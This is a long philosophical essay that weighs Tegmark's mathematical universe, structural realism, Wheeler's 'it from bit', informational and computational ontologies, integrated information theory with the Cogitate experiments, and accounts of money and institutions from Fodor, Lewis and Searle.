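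The restriction also conflicts with nearly every successful theory in physics. These theories use real numbers, most of which have infinitely many digits with no pattern, so a finite program cannot take them as input. Tegmark considers replacing them with algebraic numbers, which are solutions of equations such as *x*² = 2. Programs can handle these exactly, but physicists would lose π and many of the methods they use to solve their equations. He also suggests that continuous quantities might be approximations to something discrete, just as air seems continuous but consists of molecules. That may be true, but physicists do not yet have a working theory of this kind.

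### Whether mathematics is out there

Tegmark compares mathematics to a city that explorers map but do not build. Any intelligent beings who explored it would find the same main squares, even if they missed different side streets. Mark Alford, one of his opponents in the 2005 debate, replies that such agreement might show only that the explorers have similar minds. The grammar of a person's native language also feels as if it had to be that way. Alford imagines aliens who are unimpressed by human proofs and consider Fermat's last theorem proved because they have checked millions of examples.

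Alford's example of the aliens shows that the feeling of discovery is weak evidence for platonism, not that platonism is false. He also objects that Tegmark calls himself both a formalist and a platonist. Formalists think that mathematics is what people get by manipulating symbols according to rules, while platonists think that it is about objects. Gödel showed that no such set of rules yields every truth of arithmetic, so the two views are hard to reconcile. Tegmark replied in 2005 that perhaps only structures without undecidable statements exist physically, and in 2007 he proposed the restriction to computable structures.

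### Having a structure and being one

In *Our Mathematical Universe?*, a review of Tegmark's book, Butterfield (2014) accepts much of the argument. He agrees that reality is independent of human beings and has a fully objective description, and he is, reluctantly, a platonist. But he thinks these premises show only that the physical world instantiates a mathematical structure, not that it is one.

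A light switch, for example, instantiates the two-element group. Leaving the switch alone and flipping it combine in the same way as 0 and 1 in the group, since two flips put the switch back where it was. But the switch also has plastic and wires, which the group does not. Butterfield makes the same point about physics, whose equations include quantities such as mass and electric charge, while a pure mathematical structure contains no such quantities.

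This is a serious problem for the inference that whatever matches a mathematical structure is that structure. Isomorphic mathematical structures may be identical, but whether the physical world is purely mathematical is what is in dispute. Even within mathematics, whether isomorphic structures are identical depends on how one thinks about mathematical objects. Bertram (2025), in *On Conway's Numbers and Games, the Von Neumann Universe*, contrasts a view on which everything is built from the empty set and every set is a unique individual with one on which equality means isomorphism. Tegmark can adopt the second view by defining "structure" accordingly, but that definition would not show that a physical object such as a table is a structure.

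Butterfield thinks Tegmark's best defence would be to deny that a physical quantity is anything more than its relations to other quantities. He argues against this by comparing two imaginary worlds. The first contains a particle with a charge of +3 and another with a charge of −2, and the second is the same except that positive and negative charge are swapped throughout. The particles attract and repel each other in the same way in both worlds, but Butterfield thinks the worlds differ. If he is right, there is more to being negatively charged than a set of relations.

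The thought experiment probably won't convince anyone who doubts its conclusion, because they can say that it describes the same world twice with the labels exchanged. Butterfield claims only that it makes his view plausible. But Tegmark is the one who needs an argument, because charge could have a nature that no description conveys and that has nothing to do with human beings. His second premise states what a complete description would have to be like, but reality's independence from human beings does not guarantee that there is one.

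Piet Hut, the third participant in the 2005 debate, calls the hypothesis a category mistake. A particular chair exists, as distinct from chairs in general, but Hut has never come across a particular triangle that exists in this way. Tegmark replies that the whole universe is a single structure and that particular chairs are parts of it. This helps explain what makes a chair particular, since it can differ from other chairs by its place in the structure, but not why the whole structure should have the kind of existence that chairs have and triangles seem to lack.

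In *A Husserlian ontology of the science of physics*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) similarly charge much of the philosophy of physics with confusing physicists' models with the things modelled: "a picture of the sun is not the sun". Tegmark also warns against confusing a map with its territory, and he identifies the world with the structure that the equations describe, not with the equations themselves. But Landgrebe and Smith count that structure, such as the curved spacetime of general relativity, as part of the model. They agree with Tegmark that mathematical objects do not depend on human thought, but deny that anything physical is a mathematical object, so their objection comes down to Butterfield's.

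The charge is more damaging to *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* (2025), which argues that a final theory would leave nothing outside its mathematical description, so one of the theory's solutions would be identical with reality. A final theory would leave nothing outside its description only in the sense that no fact would be missing from it, but the conclusion requires that nothing exist besides the description.

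### Newman's objection

Russell concluded from his argument about structure that the right attitude to the physical world was "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties" (quoted in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*). Max Newman objected that this would leave people knowing almost nothing. His objection might seem even worse for Tegmark, who thinks structure is all there is.

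The three-element structure left over from "God created Adam and Eve" illustrates Newman's objection. Its only relation, *R*, holds from the first element to the second and from the first to the third. We can define *R* on a spoon, a shoe and the moon so that it holds from the spoon to the shoe, from the spoon to the moon, and between nothing else. These objects then have exactly the same structure, and we could do the same with any other three. So a physicist who reports that three unseen things stand in some relation with this structure tells us only that there are three of them.

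The same method works for any structure and any collection with the right number of members. The proof in Votsis (2003), *Is Structure Not Enough?*, pairs each member of the collection with one element of the structure and defines a relation that holds among members whenever the original relation holds among their paired elements. Logic alone guarantees that such a relation exists, so only "the number of constituting objects" is left to discover (Newman, quoted in *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma*, 2013). Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that he had been wrong.

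Newman anticipated the obvious reply that the relation between the spoon, the shoe and the moon is not real. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and pointed out that someone who knows only structure cannot tell fictitious relations from real ones. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (2019) therefore restricts the claim to physical relations that people can experience, an idea from Rudolf Carnap. Other philosophers say the relation must hold by physical necessity, but Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this amounts to restricting the relations too. These replies make the claim informative by adding something that is not structure.

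Votsis thinks the charge of triviality is empty. Someone who counts 133 objects and then another 123 learns something about the world, even though arithmetic alone gives the sum. He argues that physicists likewise discover a structure by observation, even if set theory guarantees that some relation has it. The comparison does not quite answer Newman, who objected that a purely structural claim is true of every collection of the right size. Votsis has a better reply when he adds that physicists ascribe the structure to a particular system they have observed, but in that case they know more about the system than its structure.

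Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. Newman was right if Russell meant that people know only that some relations or other make a theory true. But if Russell meant that people know how the actual relations are structured, though not which objects they relate, this knowledge is far from trivial.

Newman's objection does not refute Tegmark's view. It depends on a collection of things, like the spoon and the shoe, that exist independently of their relations and that we can relate in any way we like. In Tegmark's universe, the elements have no existence or character apart from their relations, so there are no independent things to regroup.

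But Newman's distinction between real and fictitious relations raises a different problem. A pure structure specifies only which elements each relation holds between, so every relation in Tegmark's universe is fictitious in Newman's sense. The repulsion between two electrons would be no more real than the relation between the spoon and the moon. Tegmark can accept this, since he thinks every structure is equally real. Anyone who thinks repulsion is more than a list of pairs has good reason to agree with Butterfield.

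### Making relations basic without all of mathematics

Ontic structural realists also hold that relations are more basic than the things they relate, but they need not accept that every mathematical structure exists. Their view grew out of a weaker one that John Worrall defended in 1989. He argued that scientists often keep a theory's equations when they give up its account of what exists. Einstein replaced Newton's force of gravity with curved spacetime, for example, but gravity in his theory still weakens with the square of the distance in ordinary conditions. Worrall concluded that theories can be right about structure even when they are wrong about everything else. In 1998 James Ladyman went further and proposed that structure is what fundamentally exists.

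One reason to think electrons are only positions in a network of relations is that quantum physicists do not count it as a new state when two electrons swap places. This would be puzzling if each electron were an individual in its own right.

Tegmark cites Ladyman's work as a precedent, but Butterfield does not think Ladyman meant to erase the distinction between instantiating a structure and being one. An ontic structural realist who keeps the distinction can believe in a single physical world without having to assign probabilities to all possible structures. But it is hard to say what makes a structure physical. If the answer is that the world instantiates it, one can ask what does the instantiating, since there are supposed to be no independent things underneath the structure. Bas van Fraassen objected that, on this view, what had looked like the structure of something would be all there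 is to nature.

Branahl (2025), in *Quantum Field Theory Between Rigor and Pragmatism*, accepts this consequence for fundamental physics but not for other sciences, and leaves aside whether other mathematical structures exist. In his view, an electron is "only a set of rational quantum numbers", not a yellow ball with a minus sign on it. That can't be quite right as it stands, because there are many electrons and they all have the same charge and the same amount of spin, but he can appeal to the network of relations to tell them apart.

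Relations may not be enough to do that either. One of Tegmark's examples of a structure is a set of elements with no relations at all. If it has five elements, nothing distinguishes them from each other, but there are still five rather than one. Their number seems to be a fact that relations do not explain. This is a problem for both Tegmark and ontic structural realists. Of the two views, ontic structural realism seems safer, because leaving the difference between physical and mathematical structure unexplained is a smaller problem than accepting that every structure is a world.

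### When two descriptions give the same structure

Tegmark hypothesizes that the world is a mathematical structure, so the meaning of his hypothesis depends on when two descriptions describe the same structure. He returned to this question in November 2026, defining 88 structures and a family tree of 65 mathematical theories, and using the proof-checking language Lean to verify the key theorems. He calls a particular choice of sets and functions a presentation. He gives each function as a table for a small finite set and as a short program for an infinite one. He then defines a mathematical structure as the class of all presentations that differ only in how they label the elements.

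This is the narrowest of four notions of equivalence in the paper. Tegmark links each of them to an observer who could not tell equivalent presentations apart:

| Notion | When two presentations are equivalent | What the observer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | They differ only in their labels | Observe relations, but not labels |
| Compositional | Combining the functions of either gives those of the other | Also use the result of one measurement in another |
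| Computational | The same holds if one may also test whether results are equal and act on the answer | Also compare results and decide what to do next |
| Definitional | One can define the functions of either from those of the other by referring to all the elements | Also search through every element |

Subtraction illustrates the second notion. Anyone who can subtract integers can get zero as *x* − *x*, and can add *y* to *x* as *x* − ((*y* − *y*) − *y*), so the integers with subtraction alone are compositionally equivalent to the integers with zero, addition and subtraction. Someone who can only add cannot produce zero in this way. But an observer who could search all the integers would find exactly one that changes nothing when added, so the integers with addition are definitionally equivalent to the integers with addition and zero.

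Tegmark prefers the narrowest notion because the second sometimes merges objects that mathematicians consider different, including two groups with 260 elements each. But for physics, he thinks humans roughly resemble the third observer, with limits on what they can measure and compute. The fourth does not seem to exist, since nobody has access to more than a small part of the universe.

This creates a difficulty for the 2007 argument, in which Tegmark dismissed differences with no observable effects. By that standard, two presentations that people could never tell apart should count as the same world, even if they are not isomorphic. The world would then be coarser than a mathematical structure as he now defines it. He could answer that what exists does not depend on what people can measure, but that would weaken his case against stuff with unobservable properties.

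The 2026 paper also leaves open which structures are well enough defined to exist. Tegmark considers four functions. The first gives the next prime after any number, and a program can always find it. The second gives the next prime *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. Nobody knows whether such primes run out, so a program looking for one might run forever. The third determines whether any given program will stop, which no program can do in every case. The fourth doubles any real number, which for most real numbers means reading and writing infinitely many digits. In 2007 he proposed that only structures with computable relations exist. Now he declines to say which of the four functions a genuine structure may contain. He also treats the idea that a physical system is a structure as optional and controversial.

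Tegmark still doubts that anything infinite exists physically. The most precise measurements, of length changes in gravitational wave detectors, reach about one part in 10²², which ordinary computer arithmetic can handle with a finite number of digits. But he acknowledges that physicists do not yet have a fully workable theory without the continuum.

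## Wheeler's "it from bit" and other informational ontologies

The physicist John Wheeler thought that the physical world comes from acts of observation, whereas Tegmark's universe is a timeless structure that would exist even if nobody observed any part of it. In *Information, Physics, Quantum*, Wheeler (1989) called his idea "it from bit". An "it" is anything physical, such as a particle, a field or spacetime. A "bit" is an answer to a yes-or-no question. Wheeler proposed that every it owes its meaning and "its very existence" to answers that measuring devices register.

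Wheeler's simplest example is a photon, a particle of light. A physicist asks whether a counter clicked during a certain second. If it did, people say that a photon travelled from the lamp to the counter, but Wheeler thought the click was the only fact and the travelling photon was an embellishment. Even a magnetic field, which seems to be a smooth quantity, can be measured entirely through yes-or-no records. Physicists send electrons past it on both sides and record where each one lands. Turning the field on shifts the pattern of landings.

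Wheeler and Tegmark both doubted that anything physical is truly continuous. Unlike Tegmark, Wheeler thought that the laws of physics came into being at the big bang, with no plan behind them.

### Twenty questions without a word

In *World as system self-synthesized by quantum networking*, Wheeler (1988) explains the role of observers with a version of twenty questions. Normally, a player leaves the room while friends agree on a word, then comes back and tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. In Wheeler's version, the friends secretly agree not to choose a word. Each can answer however they like, as long as they can think of a word that fits their own answer and all the earlier ones. The choice narrows with each question, until perhaps only "cloud" is left.

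The player thinks the word was there from the start, but other questions, or the same ones in a different order, would have led to a different word. The player does not decide the word alone, because the friends choose the answers. Wheeler thought that experiments on electrons work the same way. An electron has no definite position or momentum until someone measures one of them, and the apparatus for measuring one rules out measuring the other at the same time. The experimenter chooses which to measure, but nobody can predict the result.

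In *Law Without Law*, Wheeler (1983) describes an experiment in which the experimenter can delay choosing what to measure. A half-silvered mirror splits a beam of light into two routes, which cross further on. If the experimenter puts a second half-silvered mirror at the crossing, every photon arrives at the same counter, which is evidence that each one took both routes. Without that mirror, each photon arrives at one counter or the other, which seems to show that it took only one route. The experimenter can wait until the photon has almost finished its journey before deciding whether to insert the second mirror. If the light comes from a distant quasar and passes a galaxy on both sides, the experimenter could decide billions of years after the photon passed the galaxy.

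Wheeler thought that the decision affects "what we have a right to say" about the photon's history, but does not change the past. This is much weaker than his claim about existence, since a photon might have a history that nobody has a right to describe. The experiments do not force anyone to accept the stronger claim. As Profumo (2026) points out in *Cosmology as Representation*, rival interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions but give very different accounts of what exists. In David Bohm's interpretation, for example, each particle has a definite position whether or not anyone measures it.

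### Observers and the bits they supply

In 1989 Wheeler deliberately avoided the subject of consciousness, although many people take him to mean that consciousness creates reality. Scientific American's *Do Our Questions Create the World?*, for example, describes his universe as requiring observation "and thus consciousness itself". Wheeler defined an "observer-participant" as someone who operates a measuring device and helps to establish its meaning, which requires evidence that people can share. If an investigator finds the track that a cosmic-ray nucleus left in a rock a billion years ago, but an asteroid destroys the laboratory and everyone in it before the news gets out, the observation contributes nothing to establishing meaning, at least for the time being. Wheeler also expected the line between the conscious and the unconscious to fade as computers developed.

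Wheeler distinguished his view from Berkeley's by the number of quantum events involved. A dab of paint in a gallery sends about 50,000 photons into a passing visitor's eye in one second, and no single one of them matters. The same is true of the quantum events involved in a table leg, so someone about to stub a toe on it cannot avoid the collision by asking a different question.

Wheeler used the radiation left over from the big bang to estimate that the universe needs about 8 × 10⁸⁸ bits. Observers have registered only a tiny fraction of that number. He relied on observers over the next few billion years to supply the rest, and so to help make the past as well as the future. An odd consequence is that if all intelligent life died out next century, the universe it had lived in would apparently never have had enough bits.

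Observers are also physical, so Wheeler's account is circular. Physics produces observers, observers produce information, and information produces physics. He preferred a circle to an endless series of deeper levels. But if an observer's atoms exist because of measurements that themselves depend on atoms, it is still unclear why either exists.

### Measuring information

The usual measure of information comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. If a source has several possible outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the average information in one outcome, in bits, is

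$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

By Shannon's measure, tossing a fair coin gives exactly one bit of information, because the two outcomes are equally likely. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives about 0.47 bits on average, because the result is usually no surprise. A coin with two heads gives none. The measure doesn't depend on what the outcome means, so a fair toss gives one bit whether it decides who does the washing-up or who goes to prison.

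### Black holes and the cost of forgetting

Physicists came to take information seriously partly because of black holes. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole has entropy, which in this case measures how much information about its formation is hidden from everyone outside. The number of bits is

$$N=\frac{A}{4\ln 2\;\ell_P^{2}}$$

where *A* is the area of the horizon, the surface from inside which nothing can escape, and ℓ_P is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³³ centimetres. This works out at one bit for every 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ square centimetres. A black hole with the mass of the sun has a horizon with a radius of about 3 kilometres, so it hides roughly 10⁷⁷ bits. Doubling its mass doubles the radius and therefore quadruples the number of bits.

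The dependence on area was surprising because one would expect a larger volume to hold more detail. Many physicists now believe that the area of any region's boundary limits how much information the region can contain. Wheeler considered the black hole the best example of "it from bit" because the number of hidden bits fixes the black hole's size.

The other result concerns computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat:

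$$Q\geq k_B T\ln 2$$

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. To erase a memory cell, a machine has to leave it at 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. The laws of motion never turn two different states of an isolated system into one, so some trace of the difference must pass into the surroundings as heat. Experimenters have come close to this minimum with microscopic beads and tiny magnets.

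Landauer summed up his view as "information is physical". That could mean that information is a physical substance, or only that something physical always carries it. Mishra (2026), in *Information Is Not Physical*, argues that Landauer's result does not support the stronger reading. The heat comes from erasing the bit, and a bit left undisturbed in an ideal memory uses no energy. Having physical effects is also not enough to make information a substance, since shadows have physical effects and few physicists consider them a substance.

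Black holes also fit the weaker reading. The 10⁷⁷ bits measure how many ways matter could have formed the hole, so a materialist can say that the matter comes first. The dependence on area may be evidence that three-dimensional space is not fundamental, but space could derive from an unfamiliar kind of physical thing instead of information.

### What the information is about and what carries it

Mishra defines information as the structure of "physically realizable alternatives". If a particle could have turned up in any of eight equally likely places, finding it in one of them gives three bits. If it could have been in only one place, finding it there gives none. On this account, information always depends on the alternatives open to some physical system. The same bit can be stored in the polarization of a photon, the voltage of a transistor or a mark on a stone, so it is not identical to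 any of them, but it must be stored in something physical.

This definition cannot refute someone who wants to derive the physical world from information, because it includes the word "physically". Mishra also gives two incompatible accounts of erasure. In the discussion of heat, erasure eliminates an alternative, but in the discussion of a memory that has recorded a measurement, it reopens the alternatives. The accounts may conflict because the alternatives depend on what one takes as given. For example, a person who already knows that a cell holds 1 can in principle switch it to 0 without releasing the minimum heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasure. Still, anyone who says that the world is informational should be able to say what the information is about and what carries it.

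People use Wheeler's slogan for at least four claims: that everything is information, that the universe is a computation, that reality is informational structure, and that an observer's state of information comes before any external world.

Wheeler himself claimed that everything is information. His bits are about the outcomes of measurements, and are carried by physical things such as counters and photographic plates. But a counter is an "it", so it must derive from other bits, which need carriers of their own. This regress continues unless the most basic bits have no carrier. Such a bit would be a bare difference between two things with no other features, which is a small mathematical structure. Anyone who accepts that must answer Butterfield's objection that having a structure is not the same as being one. Wheeler was willing to leave "bit" without a clear definition because he expected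 the definition and the theory to arrive together. That is sensible for a research programme, but until they arrive it is hard to know what the thesis rules out.

### The universe as a computation

Pancomputationalists believe that every physical process is a computation. The computer scientists Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram have developed the idea in detail, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin says that the universe constantly computes its next state from its present one. In *Pancomputationalism* (2014), the philosopher Vincent Müller asks what this idea adds to a description of a bouncing ball. The idea might mean that calculating the ball's future is useful, or that a computation could fully explain its motion. Only the strongest reading, that bouncing is nothing but computing, is an ontology.

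Müller argues that the strongest reading is absurd. If computations settled all the physical facts, two processes that performed the same computation would be the same physical process, and a computer that simulated a hurricane would produce a real one. A pancomputationalist can reply that the computer and the hurricane match only at a coarse level, and that they would differ completely in the most basic computation, the one that is supposed to make up the universe.

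This reply answers the hurricane objection but leaves open what does the computing. Even David Deutsch, who in *It from qubit* credits the quantum theory of computation with real progress on Wheeler's question, does not think the theory can explain hardware. The same program can run on many kinds of machine, so the laws of computation do not determine which machines are possible. If the universe's computation runs on something, that thing is more basic than the computation. Otherwise, the computation is a mathematical structure, and pancomputationalism becomes a version of Tegmark's hypothesis restricted to computable structures.

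The claim that the universe could be fully described as a computation is easier to defend, but it implies little about what exists. Müller points out that one physical process usually fits several computational descriptions, and nothing in the process makes any one of them the correct one.

### Informational structure

In 2008 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed informational structural realism, which holds that reality ultimately consists of differences. A black dot on a white page is one example of a difference. Floridi thinks that differences of some kind exist whether or not anyone notices them. They are not messages, so they do not have to be about anything. But the dot differs from the page because one has ink and the other does not, whereas Floridi has to treat the difference as more basic than the things that differ. This gives him the same problem as ontic structural realists,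 who struggle to say what makes a structure physical, and calling the structure "informational" does not seem to help.

Mishra proposes adding possible relations to the actual ones. In his example, two systems have the same actual relations among their parts, but only one is near a black hole, so they have different possible futures and carry different amounts of information. The example is unconvincing because being near a black hole is itself an actual relation.

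Profumo defends a more modest view under the same name. Cosmologists have very good evidence that gravity in galaxies is stronger than their visible matter can explain, but much weaker evidence that any particular kind of dark-matter particle is responsible. Profumo suggests that the secure part of cosmology is what all equally successful descriptions share, such as patterns of correlation in the data and how easily observations could distinguish one model from another. This information is about observations, and telescopes and their records carry it. A materialist could accept all this, since it concerns what cosmologists know and leaves open what the universe consists of.

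### Algorithmic idealism

Algorithmic idealists start with an observer's state of information and try to derive the world from it. Sienicki, who developed the idea alongside the physicist Markus Müller, calls this state a "self-state" in *Algorithmic Idealism III* (2025). It includes everything the observer remembers, believes and observes. The basic question is what the observer will experience next, rather than what the world is like.

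The answer relies on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method that bases predictions on every program that could have produced the observations so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, much like Tegmark's weighting of structures, so the observer should expect the sun to keep rising. Physical laws are the regularities that such predictions reveal. Sienicki also concludes that there is no real difference between living in a simulation and living in a physical world, provided the self-states follow one another in the same way.

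Here the information is about the observer's own future, and nothing carries it. A brain is only one of the regularities in what observers experience. The view therefore resembles Mill's theory that matter is a permanent possibility of sensation, and it has the same difficulty explaining why two people see the same table. Its answer is better than Mill's, because a short program that produces one person's observations may well do so by producing a whole world with other people in it. But this does not show that those people have self-states of their own.

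Sienicki's version has further problems. He describes reality as an agent interacting with its environment, but denies that the environment exists independently. He also treats quantum probabilities as the agent's expected utility, which measures how good an outcome would be for the agent. Taken literally, this implies that a counter would click more often if the physicist wanted it to.

It is also unclear whether a self-state is an experience. If it is, algorithmic idealism is a mathematical form of ordinary idealism. If it is only information, it seems conceivable that an observer could go through all the right self-states without feeling anything.

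### Integrated information

Tegmark suggests that consciousness is how information feels when it is processed, and Chalmers proposes a psychophysical law connecting consciousness with information. John Searle has objected that information in Shannon's sense depends on an observer, while consciousness does not. The amount of information in a coin toss, for example, depends on whether one counts only heads and tails or also the angle at which the coin lands, but a pain exists regardless of what anyone chooses to count. According to *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020), the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi replied that they use a different notion of information, which concerns differences that matter to the system itself.

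Tononi first published integrated information theory, or IIT, in 2004. *The Integrated Information Theory needs Attention* (2024) explains that supporters now call the information it describes "intrinsic", to distinguish it from both Shannon's measure and the content of a message. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) begin with features that they think every experience has. Someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body has an experience that exists for them and is this one rather than another. The experience is a single whole, with no separate experience of the left half. It has limits, since it leaves out the wall behind the person's head, and it has structure, since the body is on the bed. They then look for physical systems whose causes and effects have corresponding features.

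To see what "integrated" means, suppose that two switches each copy the other at every step. If the left one is on and the right one is off, they will swap at the next step, so the pair's present state determines its next state. If the connections between them are cut, neither switch's state gives any clue to what it will do next. The pair therefore has information that its parts lack. If each switch copied only itself, separating them would lose nothing, and the pair would have no integrated information. The theory measures integrated information, written φ, by the cut that loses the least information. Unlike Shannon's measure, φ does not depend on how often each state occurs.

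IIT holds that a piece of matter is conscious if its φ is greater than that of any overlapping piece, and that its experience is identical to the structure formed by the causes and effects among its parts. This structure depends on how the physical parts affect one another, not on which program they carry out. A computer that simulated a brain perfectly might therefore have no such experience, so IIT is not a form of pancomputationalism.

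Albantakis and colleagues assume that a world exists independently of experience and describe their approach as physicalist. But by "physical" they mean only what people can observe and manipulate, and they hope to explain everything by causes and effects, without "intrinsic properties or laws". Someone who finds zombies conceivable can ask why this causal structure should feel like anything. A dualist could accept all the mathematics and treat the link between structure and experience as a psychophysical law.

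Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, argue that the theory implies an unusual kind of panpsychism. On this view, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious patch, though nearly all the patches have hardly any experience. Small minds never combine into large ones. A larger patch with more integrated information replaces them, so the puzzle of James's twelve men does not arise. The drawback is that whether a group of neurons is conscious depends on what surrounds it. Hedda Hassel Mørch objected that this conflicts with the idea that an experience exists for itself.

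The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a grid of inactive logic gates could have any amount of integrated information if it were large enough. Barrett and colleagues answer that it would experience only an empty, unchanging space. That makes the result less alarming, but the claim that a grid in which nothing happens would experience anything is still surprising.

A more basic problem is that nobody has calculated these quantities for any real physical system. The formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present one, but what a brain does next usually depends on earlier states as well. Researchers therefore use substitutes. The most successful is to send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how varied the electrical response is. The response is less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and doctors have used the measure to assess patients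 with brain injuries. But Barrett and colleagues compare this to judging a country's standard of living by its economic output. The results also fit more cautious theories, which hold that integrated information accompanies consciousness in brains but is not identical to it.

### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate Consortium has carried out the most ambitious test of IIT so far, against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on what would count as passing or failing before neutral teams ran the experiments.

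*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for a few particular targets. The researchers scanned 120 of them with magnetic resonance imaging and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

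| | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the brain represents an image** | Mainly at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably distinguished the direction a face was pointing |
| **How it does so over time** | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts |
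| **Which areas work together** | Lasting synchrony among areas at the back | Brief synchrony between visual and prefrontal areas | No lasting synchrony at the back; the planned measure supported neither theory, but a later analysis found brief prefrontal links |

Neither theory did well. The missing synchrony is the worst result for IIT, although few electrodes were in the early visual areas where it should have appeared. Information about which way a face was pointing also faded after half a second, even when the face was still in view. The missing burst at the end of an image is the worst result for the workspace theory, because the same analysis did find such bursts elsewhere in the brain. The consortium declined to name a winner. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the main lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and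 integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for further tests in monkeys and mice.

Ferrante and colleagues tested predictions about where and when activity occurs in the brain. They did not measure φ, so supporters of IIT could revise those predictions without changing the theory's mathematics. Even if every prediction had been confirmed, the results would have shown only which brain activity accompanies which experience. A materialist could interpret that correlation as an identity, a dualist as a law of nature, and an idealist as the outward appearance of a mental process. An experiment would favour an informational ontology over these views only if it detected an effect of information that the information's physical carrier does not explain, and none of the study's measurements was designed to look for one.

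## How each ontology accounts for societies and institutions

A complete ontology has to account for money as well as for pains and tables. On 18 November 1967 the British government lowered the official value of the pound from 2.80 to 2.40 US dollars. People with savings in pounds could now buy fewer dollars, although their coins and banknotes had not changed. The devaluation affected trade all over the world, even though it was neither a particle nor a feeling.

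### Why no physical description fits every devaluation

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, asks what it would take to reduce economics to physics. His example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People spend the coins with less silver and hoard the rest. To reduce this law, a physicist would need a physical description that fits all monetary exchanges and nothing else, another that fits the effects the law predicts, and a law of physics connecting the two. The descriptions would also have to fit monetary systems nobody has ever used, because laws of nature cover possible cases as well as actual ones.

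Fodor thinks there is almost no chance of reducing the laws of economics to laws of physics. People can exchange money by handing over strings of shell beads or dollar bills, or by signing a cheque. A physical description of all monetary exchanges would be a huge list joined by "or", and such a list does not make a law. Sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and friction produces heat, but it is not a further law that sunlight or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. Devaluations are just as varied. A minister may read out a statement, an official may change a number in a computer, or a king may order his mint to put less silver in the coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people define such events more by what the events do than by what they consist of.

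Fodor is willing to accept that every monetary exchange is a physical event, so his view does not make a devaluation an extra ingredient of the world. He denies only that these events form a single physical kind, much as Putnam denied it of pains in humans and octopuses. Fodor's view also explains why economic laws have exceptions. For example, a devaluation normally raises the price of imports, but not in a shop whose owner has not heard about it.

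Fodor later asked why, if physics is complete, there is anything except physics. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, finds him wavering between two answers. One is that people need economics because they could never describe a currency crisis particle by particle. The other is that the laws of economics are independent features of the world, which Loewer considers "immensely implausible". Loewer seems right, since it is hard to see how two worlds could match in every physical detail, past and future, if Gresham's law held in only one.

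The physical facts that determine whether a devaluation has happened may be spread over a wide area and a long time. An actor playing the British finance minister could make exactly the same sounds as the real one without devaluing anything, because earlier elections, laws and appointments gave the power to devalue only to the real minister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) makes a similar point about the president of the United States, who holds office only because an election took place. A materialist should therefore say that devaluations supervene on the physical world as a whole, including its history, and not on what happens in one room.

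### How money depends on people

David Lewis's theory of convention, published in 1969, explains how people can come to share a currency without ever agreeing on one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), prisoners of war have settled on cigarettes as money with no authority to guide them. Each prisoner wants to accept whatever the others will accept, and several things would do. On Lewis's definition, using cigarettes is a convention in the camp if:

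1. Everyone accepts cigarettes in exchange for goods.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to accept them.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about who accepts what.
4. Everyone prefers that all accept cigarettes, as long as nearly all do.
5. Everyone would prefer that all accept something else, such as chocolate, if nearly all accepted that instead.

These facts must also be common knowledge, which means everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The definition explains why a convention lasts, since nobody gains by abandoning it alone. But the definition may demand too much of the people involved. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language still seems to be a convention, although they would reject the fifth condition. The same would be true of money among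 people who thought only gold could be money.

Lewis's theory fits the everyday use of the pound better than it fits the devaluation, which changed the official rate in one evening, before anyone had changed their habits. John Searle's theory explains the devaluation more easily. Searle holds that institutions rest on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", which a community accepts collectively. A piece of paper from a certain government printer (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). Similarly, an announcement by the British Treasury counted as a change in the official value of the pound under the monetary arrangements of 1967. People did not have to accept this change, only the rule that gave the Treasury the power to make it. A tourist who missed the news was therefore wrong about the rate, even though the rate existed only because of what people accepted.

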